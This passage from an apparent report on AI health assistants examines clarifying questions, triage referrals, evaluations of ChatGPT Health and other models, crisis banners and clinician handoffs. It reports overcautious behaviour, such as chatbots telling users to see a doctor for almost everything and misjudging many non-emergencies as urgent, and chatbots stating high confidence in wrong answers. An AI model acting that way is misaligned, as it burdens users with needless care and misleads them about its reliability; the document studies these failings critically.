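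Developers are trying to correct this. *MedClarify* (2026) instructs a model to write a one-sentence question that would help confirm one disease and rule out another. *Linking Knowledge to Care* (2026) turns HealthBench conversations into a test of follow-up questions and labels each question by its importance for the diagnosis. These labels are more informative than a count of questions, but a question can be important for the diagnosis without changing what the person should do next.

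### Choosing questions with a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph is a database that stores facts as links between items, such as a link from influenza to fever. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* describes a program that uses one to choose questions before a language model answers. For diagnosis, it works as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 picks out the symptoms in the user's message, and the program matches them to the graph.
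2. The program retrieves up to eight diagnoses linked to those symptoms. GPT-5.5 may suggest up to three more search terms, once.
3. The program gives each diagnosis the same weight and works out which unasked symptom would, on average, narrow the list most.
4. GPT-5.5 words that symptom as a short yes-or-no question.
5. A "yes" removes every diagnosis without a link to the symptom, and a "no" removes every diagnosis with one.
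6. The program repeats steps 3 to 5 until one diagnosis remains, no question can narrow the list further, or it has asked five questions.
7. A language model receives the original message, the answers and the remaining diagnoses, and writes the reply.

If several diagnoses remain at the end, the program looks for a broader family of diseases that covers at least half of the original list. If it finds none, it declines to answer.

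In step 3, the program measures uncertainty as entropy, which is log₂ *n* bits for *n* equally likely diagnoses. Eight diagnoses have an entropy of 3 bits. If four of them share a symptom, asking about it leaves four diagnoses whether the answer is yes or no. Entropy falls to 2 bits, so the question gains 1 bit of information. If just one diagnosis has the symptom, asking about it leaves one diagnosis an eighth of the time and seven otherwise. Entropy then averages about 2.46 bits, so the gain is 0.54 bits. The program therefore gives priority to questions that split the list evenly, and three even splits would reduce eight diagnoses to one.

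The researchers tested the method on 1,034 synthetic patient records after hiding about half of the symptoms. A simulated user answered each question correctly from the full record. With the method, five language models named the exact diagnosis first in 57.7% to 71.1% of cases, compared with 0.6% to 11.0% when they answered directly or after rewording the message. This comparison is unfair because the models received a list of diagnoses to choose from only when they used the method. Without the list, they had to guess the exact wording, and always answering "viral sinusitis" would have scored 29.0%.

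Accuracy on the broad category of disease is a fairer measure. On average, it rose from 79.1% with direct answers to 89.5% with the method, a gain of about ten percentage points instead of sixty. Rewording the message first produced only 79.7%, since it adds no facts about the patient.

The second task was to decide whether a food was safe for someone, using 487 queries from which the researchers had removed the person's health condition. The program asked roughly six questions per case, and at most 11. The methods section shows that the comparison models were given the condition in their prompts, although according to the paper's abstract they answered the incomplete queries. The task therefore tests whether a model that has to ask for the condition, but has guideline evidence from the graph, can match one that was given the condition from the start, rather than whether asking is better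 than guessing.

The method reduced wrong approvals of unsafe foods for two of these three models. Claude Opus 4.8 wrongly approved 6 of the 186 unsafe foods with the method and 42 without it, and GPT-5.5 approved 14 instead of 22. Gemini 3.1 Pro approved more unsafe foods with the method, 26 instead of 5, though it also banned fewer safe ones.

For triage, the larger problem is that narrowing a list of diagnoses doesn't necessarily improve the advice. Viral sinusitis, viral sore throat and acute bronchitis made up 67.8% of the diagnosis cases. Telling these apart lowers entropy, but most people with any of them need much the same care. A question that rules out one rare, dangerous cause barely lowers entropy, yet it may be the only one worth asking. A developer could keep the graph but score each question by how much it lowers the expected harm from misses and false alarms.

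The method also assumes that every answer is correct and every patient has typical symptoms. Someone with meningitis but no stiff neck would answer "no" when asked about that symptom, and the program would permanently rule out meningitis. A real version would need to lower the diagnosis's weight after such an answer, as a likelihood ratio does, without ruling it out.

### What asking costs

People will answer several questions if they notice them. In one of the interview studies in *Towards Better Health Conversations*, eight of ten participants preferred a chatbot that asked questions for several turns before answering to one that answered immediately. All ten answered its questions, even though the conversations lasted 4 to 16 turns. In the next study, the chatbot scattered questions through long answers, and only one of ten participants answered any of them directly. One participant thought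 they were rhetorical. The final version showed its current answer in a separate column, so only the questions appeared in the main chat.

A 16-turn interview could dangerously delay care in an emergency, and even when there is no emergency, some people will give up. *Designing and Evaluating a Conversational Agent for Early Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease* (2025) reports that 11 of 30 chatbot interviews ended early. Patients stopped two because they took too long, each after more than an hour, and the chatbot ended seven after mistaking something for a request to stop.

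In the example of 1,000 headaches, suppose that everyone who leaves without replying stays at home. Asking first would then do more harm than sending everyone to hospital if more than about 55% of users left. Few services are likely to lose that many people over one question, but a long interview could drive them away. Breda and colleagues enrolled 40,000 people, of whom 13,917 completed a conversation. Many of the others may never have started one, so these figures don't give an abandonment rate. They also aren't broken down by version, so they don't show whether questions drove people away. Listing the emergency signs before the first question would protect some of those who leave.

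Combining questions saves turns but makes each turn harder to answer. In *Evaluating the Challenges of LLMs in Real-world Medical Follow-up* (2025), merging similar items on patient follow-up forms cut the number of turns by 28% to 64%, but the patients were simulated, so the result doesn't show whether real patients would lose patience. A participant in the Alzheimer's study wanted multi-part questions broken up, and *PatientAgentBench* (2026) marks assistants down for routinely asking several things at once. Two closely related questions per message seem a reasonable limit, and one is better for a frightened or confused person.

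A badly worded question can be worse than none, because the assistant will rely on the answer. Suppose it asks, "The pain built up gradually, didn't it?", and half the people who would have reported a sudden onset agree. The likelihood ratio of the reassuring answer rises from 0.2 to about 0.6, and about 18 of the 30 people with an emergency stay at home, up from 5. The assistant would still estimate a 0.6% risk for those who agree, when the true figure is 1.9%. "How long did the pain take to reach its worst?" doesn't suggest an answer. Unfamiliar terms can cause the same error, since someone who doesn't know what "photophobia" means may say no.

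### What trials with real users have measured

The largest trial, by Breda and colleagues, ran from June 2025 to April 2026. They randomly assigned users to one of five versions of the chatbot. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer chatbots do, and the other four asked for more information. The chatbot's answer counted as accurate if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the user later reported from a health professional. The four versions that asked questions were on average 27.6% more accurate than the user-led one, and each did significantly better.

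Chatbot versions that followed the standard topics of a medical history were accurate in 77.5% of cases, compared with 72.1% for versions in which the model decided what to ask, but the difference was not statistically significant. For diagnosis, asking questions at all seems to have mattered more than having a clinician write them. The chatbot ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now old, but newer models still seldom ask questions without instructions, as CARE-Bench shows. Only 1,228 of the 13,917 users supplied a diagnosis to check against, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

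*Towards Better Health Conversations* also compared its question-asking chatbot with ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 130 participants tried both in random order, using their own health questions. They found the question-asking chatbot more helpful and better tailored to them, but had no clear preference about which to use for a future question, so the benefit may not be enough to change people's habits.

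In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), researchers offered 5,960 US adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two agents that led them through preparing for a medical visit. People who used the agents were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. Clinicians rated the agents' conversations as more comprehensive, and rated safety similarly high for all three versions.

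None of these trials measured whether questions led people to make better decisions about seeking care. More accurate diagnoses should help, but a person can receive the right diagnosis and still wait too long, or go to hospital with a cold. A direct test would randomly assign people to a chatbot that asks questions or one that doesn't, then follow them to see whether they sought the care they turned out to need.

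### Facts that medical knowledge cannot supply

Sometimes the assistant can fill a gap without asking a question. *Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (Bali, Arakawa and colleagues, 2026) studied 73 skin cancer patients who practised a 14-step wound-care routine on a mock wound. The patients could talk to a voice assistant, which a researcher secretly operated and which couldn't see them. They asked 171 questions, of which 160 needed a reply. 67 of those replies (41.9%) depended on something the instructions couldn't contain, such as what the patient was holding ("Is this the tape?"), how the dressing looked or what they had already done.

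The researchers then put the questions to seven language models, adding medical information in stages. With only the conversation so far, the models made errors in 68% of replies on average. Adding the full procedure lowered this to 63%, and a four-page care handout lowered it to 55%. The best model still made errors in 39% of replies. Incorrect medical or procedural advice remained the most common error for most models, so more medical information might help further. But about a third of the remaining errors came from assuming something about the patient's situation, such as confirming that an object the model couldn't see was the tape.

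The extra information also caused some new errors. Adding the full procedure led 35 replies to tell patients about a later step before they had finished the current one, and corrected this error in only 7. The models could see what came next in the procedure, but not whether the patient was ready for it. In another test, six models, some of them newer, still made errors in 47.5% of replies on average despite explicit instructions not to assume unseen facts or move ahead. GPT-4o graded the replies, and its agreement with human graders was substantial but imperfect, so the exact rates are uncertain.

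A medical professional and another researcher wrote reference replies using the same information. When a fact was missing, they asked for clarification in only 4 cases. They described the object the patient needed in 36 and gave a criterion or condition for the patient to check in 5. Based on these replies, Bali and colleagues propose choosing a response according to who can establish the missing fact. The headache examples below are invented.

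| Who can establish the fact | Response | Wound care | Headache |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The assistant has it already | Answer | Either side of the dressing can face the wound | The pain peaked within seconds, so call 999 |
| The patient can judge it | Give a description or criterion | The dressing should cover the whole wound | Go to A&E if you have hit your head in the last three months |
| The patient can report it | Ask | What does the label say? | Which medicines do you take? |
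| Neither can | Withhold the judgment, and escalate if needed | I can't confirm that, so bring it to your next visit | A stiff neck could mean an infection, so go to A&E |

Bali and colleagues have not tested this design. It also depends on the patient being able to apply the criterion, and some people can't see a wound well enough to judge whether a dressing covers it. Giving a criterion saves a turn, but the assistant doesn't find out how the patient applied it. A question is better when the assistant needs the answer to work with, such as a list of medicines to check for interactions.

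### When to stop

The assistant should stop asking when no remaining answer could change its advice, even if the diagnosis is still open. In the earlier example, a reassuring answer lowered the chance of an emergency to 0.6%. Only an answer with a likelihood ratio above about 3.3 would raise it past 2%. Learning of a recent head injury might raise it that far, so it may be worth asking about one, but learning whether the pain is dull or throbbing almost certainly wouldn't.

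A fixed limit, such as five questions, prevents endless interviews, but the assistant also needs something to say when it gets there. Some versions of the chatbot that Breda and colleagues tested had instructions to apologise and decline to list any conditions if the user had answered nothing after six turns. That is reasonable in a study of diagnosis, but it would leave a worried person with no next step. An assistant giving triage advice can instead turn each important unanswered question into a conditional referral: "You haven't said whether you've hit your head. If you have in the last three months, go to A&E now."

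## Telling people where to seek care and how soon

If the assistant replies to the headache message with "see a doctor", the user still has to decide which doctor to see, whether to go tonight or next week, and what to do if the pain gets worse in the meantime. In a good referral, the assistant answers as many of these questions as it can.

### What a good referral contains

A useful referral tells people where to go, how soon and why, and which changes mean they should get help sooner. For example, the person with the headache may have mentioned vomiting, which the NHS treats as a reason for an urgent appointment.

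| Part | Example | What can go wrong without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Where | "Ask your GP for an urgent appointment, or ring 111 if the surgery is closed" | The user goes to A&E, or gives up when the surgery doesn't answer |
| How soon | "Do this today" | The user books the next routine appointment |
| Why | "A new headache with vomiting needs an examination" | The user doubts the advice, or can't explain to a receptionist why it is urgent |
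| What to watch for | "Call 999 if you become confused or weak, or have a seizure" | The user gets worse but waits for the appointment |

Doctors call the last part safety-netting. An assistant bases its advice on the user's condition at one moment, and advice that was right at six in the evening may be wrong by midnight if that condition changes. The user may not come back to the chat to report the change, so the assistant has to describe in advance which changes to watch for.

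The right place to seek care depends on where the user lives. Britain's 111 phone line and US insurers' nurse lines, for example, each serve only one country. OpenAI's physician reviewers also found that GPT-5.5 Instant's replies failed less often to adapt to local healthcare.

Assistants should be just as careful about timing. Words such as "soon" and "promptly" leave the user to pick the deadline. "Today" and "within 48 hours" are both clear, but they can differ by more than a day, which matters for an illness that gets worse by the hour.

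### "See a doctor" and conditional referrals

Chatbots tell users to see a doctor for almost everything, as the Charité study's counts showed, because that advice is almost always defensible. A user who gets the same advice for a cold and for chest pain can't tell from it how urgent either one is.

A conditional referral can be much more precise without the assistant knowing more. Diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) is an emergency in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic, and people with type 1 diabetes can test for it at home by measuring their ketones. Suppose 100 people with type 1 diabetes write that they are thirsty and feel sick. Of these, 30 have DKA, and 20 of the 100, including 6 of the 30, have no way to test. If the tests are accurate and everyone does as the assistant advises, four versions of the advice have these results:

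| Advice | People with DKA who stay at home | People without DKA who go to hospital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "See a doctor in the next day or two" | 30 | 0 |
| "Go to hospital now" | 0 | 70 |
| "Check your ketones, and go now if they are high" | 6 | 0 |
| "Check your ketones, and go now if they are high or you can't check" | 0 | 14 |

The numbers are invented, and real tests and people are less reliable. But the last two rows show why a conditional referral should also tell people what to do if they can't check the condition. With that short instruction added, the six people with DKA who stay home under the third version would go in for care.

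A reply should also include only a few conditions. HealthBench, OpenAI's set of test conversations, includes cases where the need for emergency care depends on a missing fact. According to You and colleagues' summary of its standard, a good reply makes clear when immediate care is needed, either describes the likely scenarios or asks for the missing fact, and leaves out rare and irrelevant scenarios. A reply with fifteen conditions would cover more emergencies, but a frightened person would have to read all fifteen to find the one that applies.

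An AI health assistant should not make a referral conditional on something the user has already reported. If someone writes that their ketones are high, replying "go now if your ketones are high" leaves them to work out that the advice applies to them. The assistant should tell them to go now, and should do the same whenever the known facts already put the risk well above the threshold for escalation.

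### How ChatGPT Health did in a test of urgency advice

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate space in ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York began testing whether it sent people to the right level of care. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026) used 30 clinical scenarios. Each had one version with only symptoms and history and another that added data such as vital signs and laboratory results, making 60 vignettes, or short written cases.

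The researchers ran each vignette in 16 variants, for a total of 960 answers. The variants changed the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the right level of urgency for each vignette. They accepted only one level for half the vignettes and two neighbouring levels for the rest.

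The prompt required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters, from A (monitor at home) to D (go to the emergency department now). It also had to choose when it would normally have asked a clarifying question. These are the results for the vignettes with one right level:

| Right level | Answers | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
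| B: see a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
| D: emergency department now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

ChatGPT Health did well on cases of intermediate urgency and badly on the least and most urgent ones. Its 52% under-triage rate for emergencies drew the most attention, but that figure comes from only two illnesses, asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA). Of the 33 emergency answers that were not urgent enough, 28 were about asthma and five were about DKA, all five in the version of the case that included laboratory results.

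The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, bacterial meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 answers right, though OpenAI may have updated the model by then. Adding these answers to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure estimates how often ChatGPT Health missed real emergencies, because both depend on which cases the researchers chose. A reviewer also pointed out in the peer review file for Ramaswamy and colleagues' paper that the variants mostly did not change the answers. The 960 answers therefore amount to far fewer independent tests.

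ChatGPT Health's explanations are more informative than the rate. The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. Several answers took the patient's ability to still speak in full sentences as reassuring and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. Several of the DKA answers named the condition correctly but gave the same advice because the patient was alert and could sip fluids. These answers described the patient's current state accurately but gave too little weight to how it was likely to progress. One of them also advised seeking emergency care sooner if persistent vomiting developed, but the score was based on one letter and didn't reflect such safety-netting.

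In the home-care cases, ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 34% of its answers when the vignette included test or examination results, and in 95% when it did not. Some of these errors are debatable. The cases included rectal bleeding in a young adult and blood in the urine after exercise, and the correct answer was still "monitor at home" when the results were left out. Many doctors would want to examine someone with rectal bleeding before telling them to stay at home.

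### When relatives play down the symptoms

A remark from friends or family that the symptoms were nothing much clearly affected ChatGPT Health's advice, but only in borderline cases, meaning vignettes with two acceptable levels. In those cases, the advice differed from its baseline in 13.3% of answers with such a remark and 3.3% without one. The paper reports this as an odds ratio of 11.7, which sounds more dramatic than a rise of ten percentage points. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.7 to 36.6.

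Of the 40 answers that differed from the baseline, 21 were less urgent and 19 more urgent. Only 3 of all 480 borderline answers fell below the lower acceptable level. Where the only right level was C or D, under-triage was slightly lower with the remark than without it, but the difference was not significant. These effects are milder than those in *MedPRESS*, which found that models often give way to a patient who argues. One remark in a single message may put less pressure on a model than several turns of pushback.

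Race, gender and barriers to care had no statistically significant effect, but the study was too small to rule one out. The results for race are compatible with Black patients having anywhere from half to more than seven times the odds of under-triage.

### How much depends on the form of the answer

A month after the study came out, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) at Macquarie University argued in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that much of the emergency failure rate came from the test itself. They objected that no ordinary user makes a chatbot answer with a single letter or forbids it to ask questions.

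In their first experiment, which used their own cases, they gave five models an asthma emergency 25 times in each of two formats. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in all 25 free-text answers, but in only 4, 6 and 0, respectively, of the 25 answers that had to include a letter. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. In an early version of the paper, they interpreted this experiment as evidence that natural conversation restores the models' performance.

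The second experiment did not support that conclusion, and the current version drops it. The researchers tested six models on the original 60 vignettes, without the variants. They also had a language model rewrite each vignette in words a patient might use, keeping the same facts, and a physician checked the rewrites.

| Wording | Form of answer | Accuracy on all 60 vignettes | Emergencies under-triaged |
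| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient's | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient's | Letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

With the same patient-style messages, the under-triage rate was 50% when the models answered in free text and 21% when they had to answer with a letter. But the emergency figures are based on four vignettes, two versions each of the asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis cases, so one difficult vignette can change the rate by up to 25 percentage points.

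All the free-text answers that counted as under-triage were scored at the 24–48 hour level. For DKA without laboratory results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, to see someone today, and to go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. This is the fourth version of the advice in the table of 100 people with diabetes. The two language models that converted the answers to letters were told to score the main recommendation and ignore the contingencies, so "today" became "within 24–48 hours".

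About 60% of all 720 free-text answers to the patient-style messages gave conditional advice, making escalation depend on something the patient had to check or report. About 37% asked the patient at least one question, and 9% asked for a measurement before a decision. The researchers counted these with keyword searches, so the shares are approximate. Even so, the usual free-text answer was a plan that depended on the patient's next step, which a single-letter answer can't express.

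The free-text advice may still not have been good enough, because many users skim. Someone who stops reading at "get seen today" may ring a surgery that has no appointments left and decide to wait until morning. Scoring the main recommendation is a reasonable way to estimate what such a user takes away. An assistant can reduce this problem by putting the emergency condition first: "Check your ketones now. If they are high or you can't check, go to the emergency department. If they are normal, see a doctor today."

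Clinicians also disagree about how urgently the asthma patient needed care. According to Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026), Ramaswamy told NBC News that any doctor would send the patient to the emergency room. The physician who audited answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues thought advice to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours was appropriate for the version with symptoms only. The case for emergency care is stronger in the version with measurements, which included low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide in the blood, both signs of failing breathing. One physician's audit of a small sample can't settle the disagreement, but it suggests that part of the 52% reflects where the researchers set the threshold for an emergency.

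### What the reply leaves open

ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested six general models through programming interfaces. The study log for the original test lists a different model, a version of GPT-5 mini. The reply therefore can't show that ChatGPT Health would have given better advice in free text, though it does show that a rate measured in one format is a poor guide to the rate in another.

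The comparison between the two papers is also less reliable than it looks. In the variant that the six models received, ChatGPT Health under-triaged one of the four emergency vignettes (25%), which is not far from the six models' 17%. But this was the only one of the 16 variants in which ChatGPT Health sent the asthma patient described by symptoms alone to the emergency department, so the 25% probably understates how often it under-triages emergencies.

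The reply also cannot separate what the models recommended from how the researchers scored it. The models wrote a new answer for each format, so a model may actually have recommended less urgent care in free text, as well as losing credit when the judges converted its prose into a letter.

Error rates with real users could be higher or lower than those Ramaswamy and colleagues measured. They argue that their rates are probably a minimum, because real users give messier information than a vignette does. But real users can also answer questions, which the prompt didn't allow the model to ask. Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose a test that would help, in which the model can ask questions, gets answers from a script, and is scored only on its final advice.

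### OpenAI's response and the models since

Medical Economics reported in March that an OpenAI spokesperson had made a similar objection to the study. The spokesperson argued that ChatGPT Health is for conversations in which people answer follow-up questions, and that it does not normally give a single triage decision from one message. The company also said that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still improving the model.

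The first point is a fair criticism of the test, but it defends the assistant only if the assistant asks questions. Most free-text answers in the Macquarie experiment contained no question, and the models in CARE-Bench usually failed to ask when they should have.

The second point no longer applies. In July, OpenAI began opening its health features to all adult users in the US. It also stopped requiring users to enter a separate space, after finding that people with access had held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. Even for these users, a test of the separate space would therefore have missed most of the health advice they received.

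The models have changed too. GPT-5.5 Instant came out in May, and GPT-5.6 models later replaced it (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates*, 2026). OpenAI had physicians test the health features before the July launch, but its announcements do not include a rerun of the January vignettes. The 52% figure therefore applies to an earlier version of the product, and there is no equivalent figure for its successor.

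A large test from November shows why such a figure should be reported with the size of the errors. *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026) ran two triage systems, PLT and rPLT, on 10,030 patient encounters, using the Emergency Severity Index, which runs from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). PLT rated 67% of the level 1 patients as less urgent than they were, a higher rate than ChatGPT Health's. However, nearly all of these patients were placed at level 2, and only 1.9% were placed at levels 3 to 5, compared with 45% for rPLT.

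For someone at home, levels 1 and 2 would normally both mean "go now". With the two levels merged, PLT missed about 9% of the 6,057 patients who needed that advice, and rPLT missed about 41%. Keeping the levels separate gives figures of about 21% and 49%, which makes the systems look much more alike than they would be for a patient deciding whether to leave home. Both systems also gave many level 3 patients too urgent a level (66% for PLT and 49% for rPLT).

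### HealthBench's emergency and context tests

HealthBench, which OpenAI built with 262 physicians, contains 5,000 health conversations. For each conversation, physicians wrote a list of criteria for the next reply. A reply earns points for helpful behavior, such as telling the user to call an ambulance, and loses points for harmful behavior. The conversations fall into seven themes, two of which directly concern referrals.

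In the emergency-referral theme, the person needs emergency care in some cases and does not in others, and in the rest it depends on a fact missing from the conversation. The context-seeking theme tests whether a model asks for important information it lacks.

In September 2026, You et al. used 453 of the emergency-referral conversations to test whether models could tell the three kinds apart. The models' reasoning was off or reduced.

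| Model | Emergencies recognised (of 139) | Conditional cases recognised (of 180) | Conditional cases sent straight to emergency care | Non-emergencies recognised (of 134) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.6% | 76.1% | 16.7% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.1% | 61.7% | 35.0% | 53.0% |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.4% | 70.0% | 23.3% | 50.7% |
| Jev | 95.7% | 85.6% | 11.7% | 54.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.2% | 78.9% | 15.0% | 56.0% |

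All five models recognised nearly every emergency, though GPT-5.6 Sol missed two. In a 2015 audit cited by You and colleagues, 23 symptom checkers gave appropriate triage advice in only 57% of evaluations. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but missing a well-described emergency is no longer the typical error.

The models now typically err by being too cautious. They misjudged between 30% and 49% of the non-emergencies, though they rarely sent these people straight to emergency care. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 3 cases and chose a conditional referral in 37. An unnecessary conditional referral takes a moment to read and may cause some worry, but it is much less of a burden than an unnecessary night in A&E. Sending someone straight to emergency care when they need only a conditional referral is a more serious error, and GPT-5.6 Luna made it in more than a third of such cases.

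The models in this test chose from three categories rather than writing replies, so the test doesn't show whether they would word the referral well. GPT-5.6 Sol also missed most of the points in CARE-Bench where it should have asked a question. It seems better at recognizing that its advice depends on a missing fact than at stopping to ask for it, which is one reason to have it say in the referral how its advice depends on that fact.

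*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded Google's AI Overviews for accuracy and completeness on HealthBench questions. The Overviews earned 62.0% of the available points on emergency referrals, the highest of the seven themes, and 35.2% on context seeking. Of the 146 emergency Overviews that could lose points for inaccurate or harmful content, 13.0% contained some. The context-seeking score measures only accuracy and completeness, not how often the Overviews asked for missing facts.

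Overall HealthBench scores are less useful for judging referrals because they combine all seven themes. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that HealthBench was among the hardest open-ended tests in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks, but a low overall score might come from poor explanations as easily as from missed emergencies.

HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI cites for its newest models, tests how well models help clinicians. *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*, from Becker's Physician Leadership, reports a score of 59.0 for GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's workspace for clinicians, compared with 43.7 for physicians with unlimited time and internet access. But a model that gives doctors excellent help with difficult cases can still tell a patient at home to wait too long.

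### Whether people follow the advice

A correct referral helps only if the person acts on it, which vignette tests can't measure because they involve no real patients. Xi (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions*, summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues that looked at both what patients intended to do and the care they sought. After using an AI symptom-assessment platform, patients were less uncertain, and the platform promoted more appropriate use of care. This finding may not apply to chatbots, because people open a symptom checker to find out what to do, while a chatbot user may want a test result explained and not expect to be told to go to hospital.

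Models now recognise nearly all well-described emergencies, so getting more people to act on the advice may help more than improving recognition further. Suppose a model recognises 98.6% of emergencies, as GPT-5.6 Sol did, and 70% of the people it tells to seek emergency care do so. About 69 of every 100 people with an emergency would then get care. Perfect recognition would raise that to 70, while increasing the share who act to 80% would raise it to about 79. The 70% is invented, but the conclusion holds for any figure well below 100%.

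Some of the obstacles are practical, such as distance and cost. ChatGPT receives more than 580,000 health messages a week from places over 30 minutes' drive from a hospital, according to Medical Economics. The assistant might ask these users whether someone can drive them, and tell them when to call an ambulance instead. If a user says they can't afford a visit, naming a low-cost clinic might help more than repeating "see a doctor".

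A reviewer of the Mount Sinai study thought people with an emergency were more likely to call 911 than to consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that the tool is free, available day and night, and open to people with serious symptoms. Both can be right, depending on the emergency. Someone with crushing chest pain may well call for help directly, but someone whose asthma has been getting worse for 12 hours might ask a chatbot about it.

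The effect of triage advice on emergency departments depends on what people would have done without it. Telling someone to go to A&E adds no visit if they had already decided to go, but telling them that a pharmacist can help may prevent one. Over-triage adds visits only when it sends in people who would have stayed at home. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask users what they intend to do before the chatbot answers, and then check what care they sought. Without a comparison group, they still couldn't be sure that the chatbot caused any change, because symptoms also get better or worse on their own.

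### Crisis messages

A crisis message directs someone who may be thinking about suicide to support. In ChatGPT Health, it was a "Help is available" banner below the reply, with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline, a US service. Because the banner was separate, the reply could still give sound advice when the banner was missing.

In the main test, ChatGPT Health showed the banner in all 16 variants of one vignette about suicidal thoughts, but in none when the vignette also included normal laboratory results. The person's risk and the urgency advice were the same in both versions. Ramaswamy and colleagues then tested seven scenarios about suicidal thoughts, again using two versions of each and 16 variants per version. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 answers and never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes.

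The banner counts support a weaker claim than the one in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*, where the senior author, Girish Nadkarni, describes the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers when the person had identified a method, and in 23 of 96 when they had active suicidal thoughts but had not identified a method. All 23 came from a single scenario. In the scenario classed as passive suicidal thoughts, the least severe group, the banner appeared in only 2 of 32 answers. The researchers' response to reviewers reports no systematic relationship between the banner and severity.

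An unreliable crisis banner is a serious problem because many people may need one. By OpenAI's count, cited in Medical Economics, more than a million ChatGPT users a week send messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Normal blood results do not make such a message less concerning, so developers should base the banner on what the person has written about their thoughts and intentions. They can test this by adding irrelevant facts to a message and checking that the banner still appears.

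A chatbot's stated confidence is no use as the trigger for escalation. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) tested chatbots on messages that contained all the facts needed to judge urgency, and asked them to rate their confidence in each answer. The chatbots judged 23 emergencies less urgent than they were, each time with high confidence. They also reported high confidence in 95.6% of all their answers, so the rating did almost nothing to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

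Crisis messages need the same parts as other referrals. They should name a service the person can reach, tell them to contact it now, and say what to do if they can't get through or are in immediate danger. A banner with a US number does little for someone in Britain. Mount Sinai advises people with thoughts of self-harm to contact 988 or go to an emergency department, which gives them a second option if the first fails.

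Ramaswamy and colleagues counted how often banners appeared, but not how many people called. A company could record how many people tap the link, but a tap doesn't show that they spoke to anyone, and some people will call from another phone without tapping it.

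## Handing the case to a clinician

Unlike a referral, a handoff doesn't depend on the user making the call, but it works only if a clinician actually takes the case.

### When a handoff is complete

Suppose the person with the headache has mentioned vomiting, and the assistant works with a nurse service. The handoff is complete when:

1. a named person or service has received the case;
2. they have the facts, including what the assistant has already advised and what it did not find out;
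3. they have accepted responsibility for the next step; and
4. the user knows who will get in touch, by when, and what to do until then.

A user who reads "A nurse will contact you soon" can't tell whether a nurse has accepted the case, the message is sitting in an unread inbox, or no nurse service exists. So the user needs a deadline and instructions for what to do if nobody calls: "Priya from the nurse team will ring you by 7pm. If she hasn't, call 111. If you become confused or weak, call 999 at once."

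| | Live transfer | Later review | Booking link |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What happens | A clinician joins the chat or rings straight away | A clinician reads the case later and replies | The user chooses an appointment |
| What the service needs | Clinicians on duty whenever users are | Enough clinicians to meet a stated deadline | Free appointments |
| How it tends to fail | Nobody is available | The patient gets worse while the case waits | The user doesn't book, or the clinician never sees the chat |

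A booking link on its own is a referral, because the user still has to act. A booking comes close to a handoff if the assistant makes it, the clinician receives the chat beforehand, and someone follows up if the user doesn't attend. For a headache with vomiting, a review within an hour or two might be soon enough, but a sudden, extreme headache still needs a 999 call.

### Services that already involve clinicians

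*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes several services that combine chatbots with clinicians. At K Health, a virtual clinic, a chatbot interviews the patient and drafts possible diagnoses and treatments. A licensed clinician then reads the transcript and deals with the patient. Nobody gets a prescription until a physician has reviewed the case.

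Mo, a chatbot from the French company Alan, is closer to a live transfer. Alan assigns every conversation to a general practitioner, who must rate each reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over. At the end, the doctor reviews the whole conversation and writes a summary for the patient. Mo does not handle high-risk conversations. Therabot, a mental health chatbot, can pass a conversation to a clinician within minutes.

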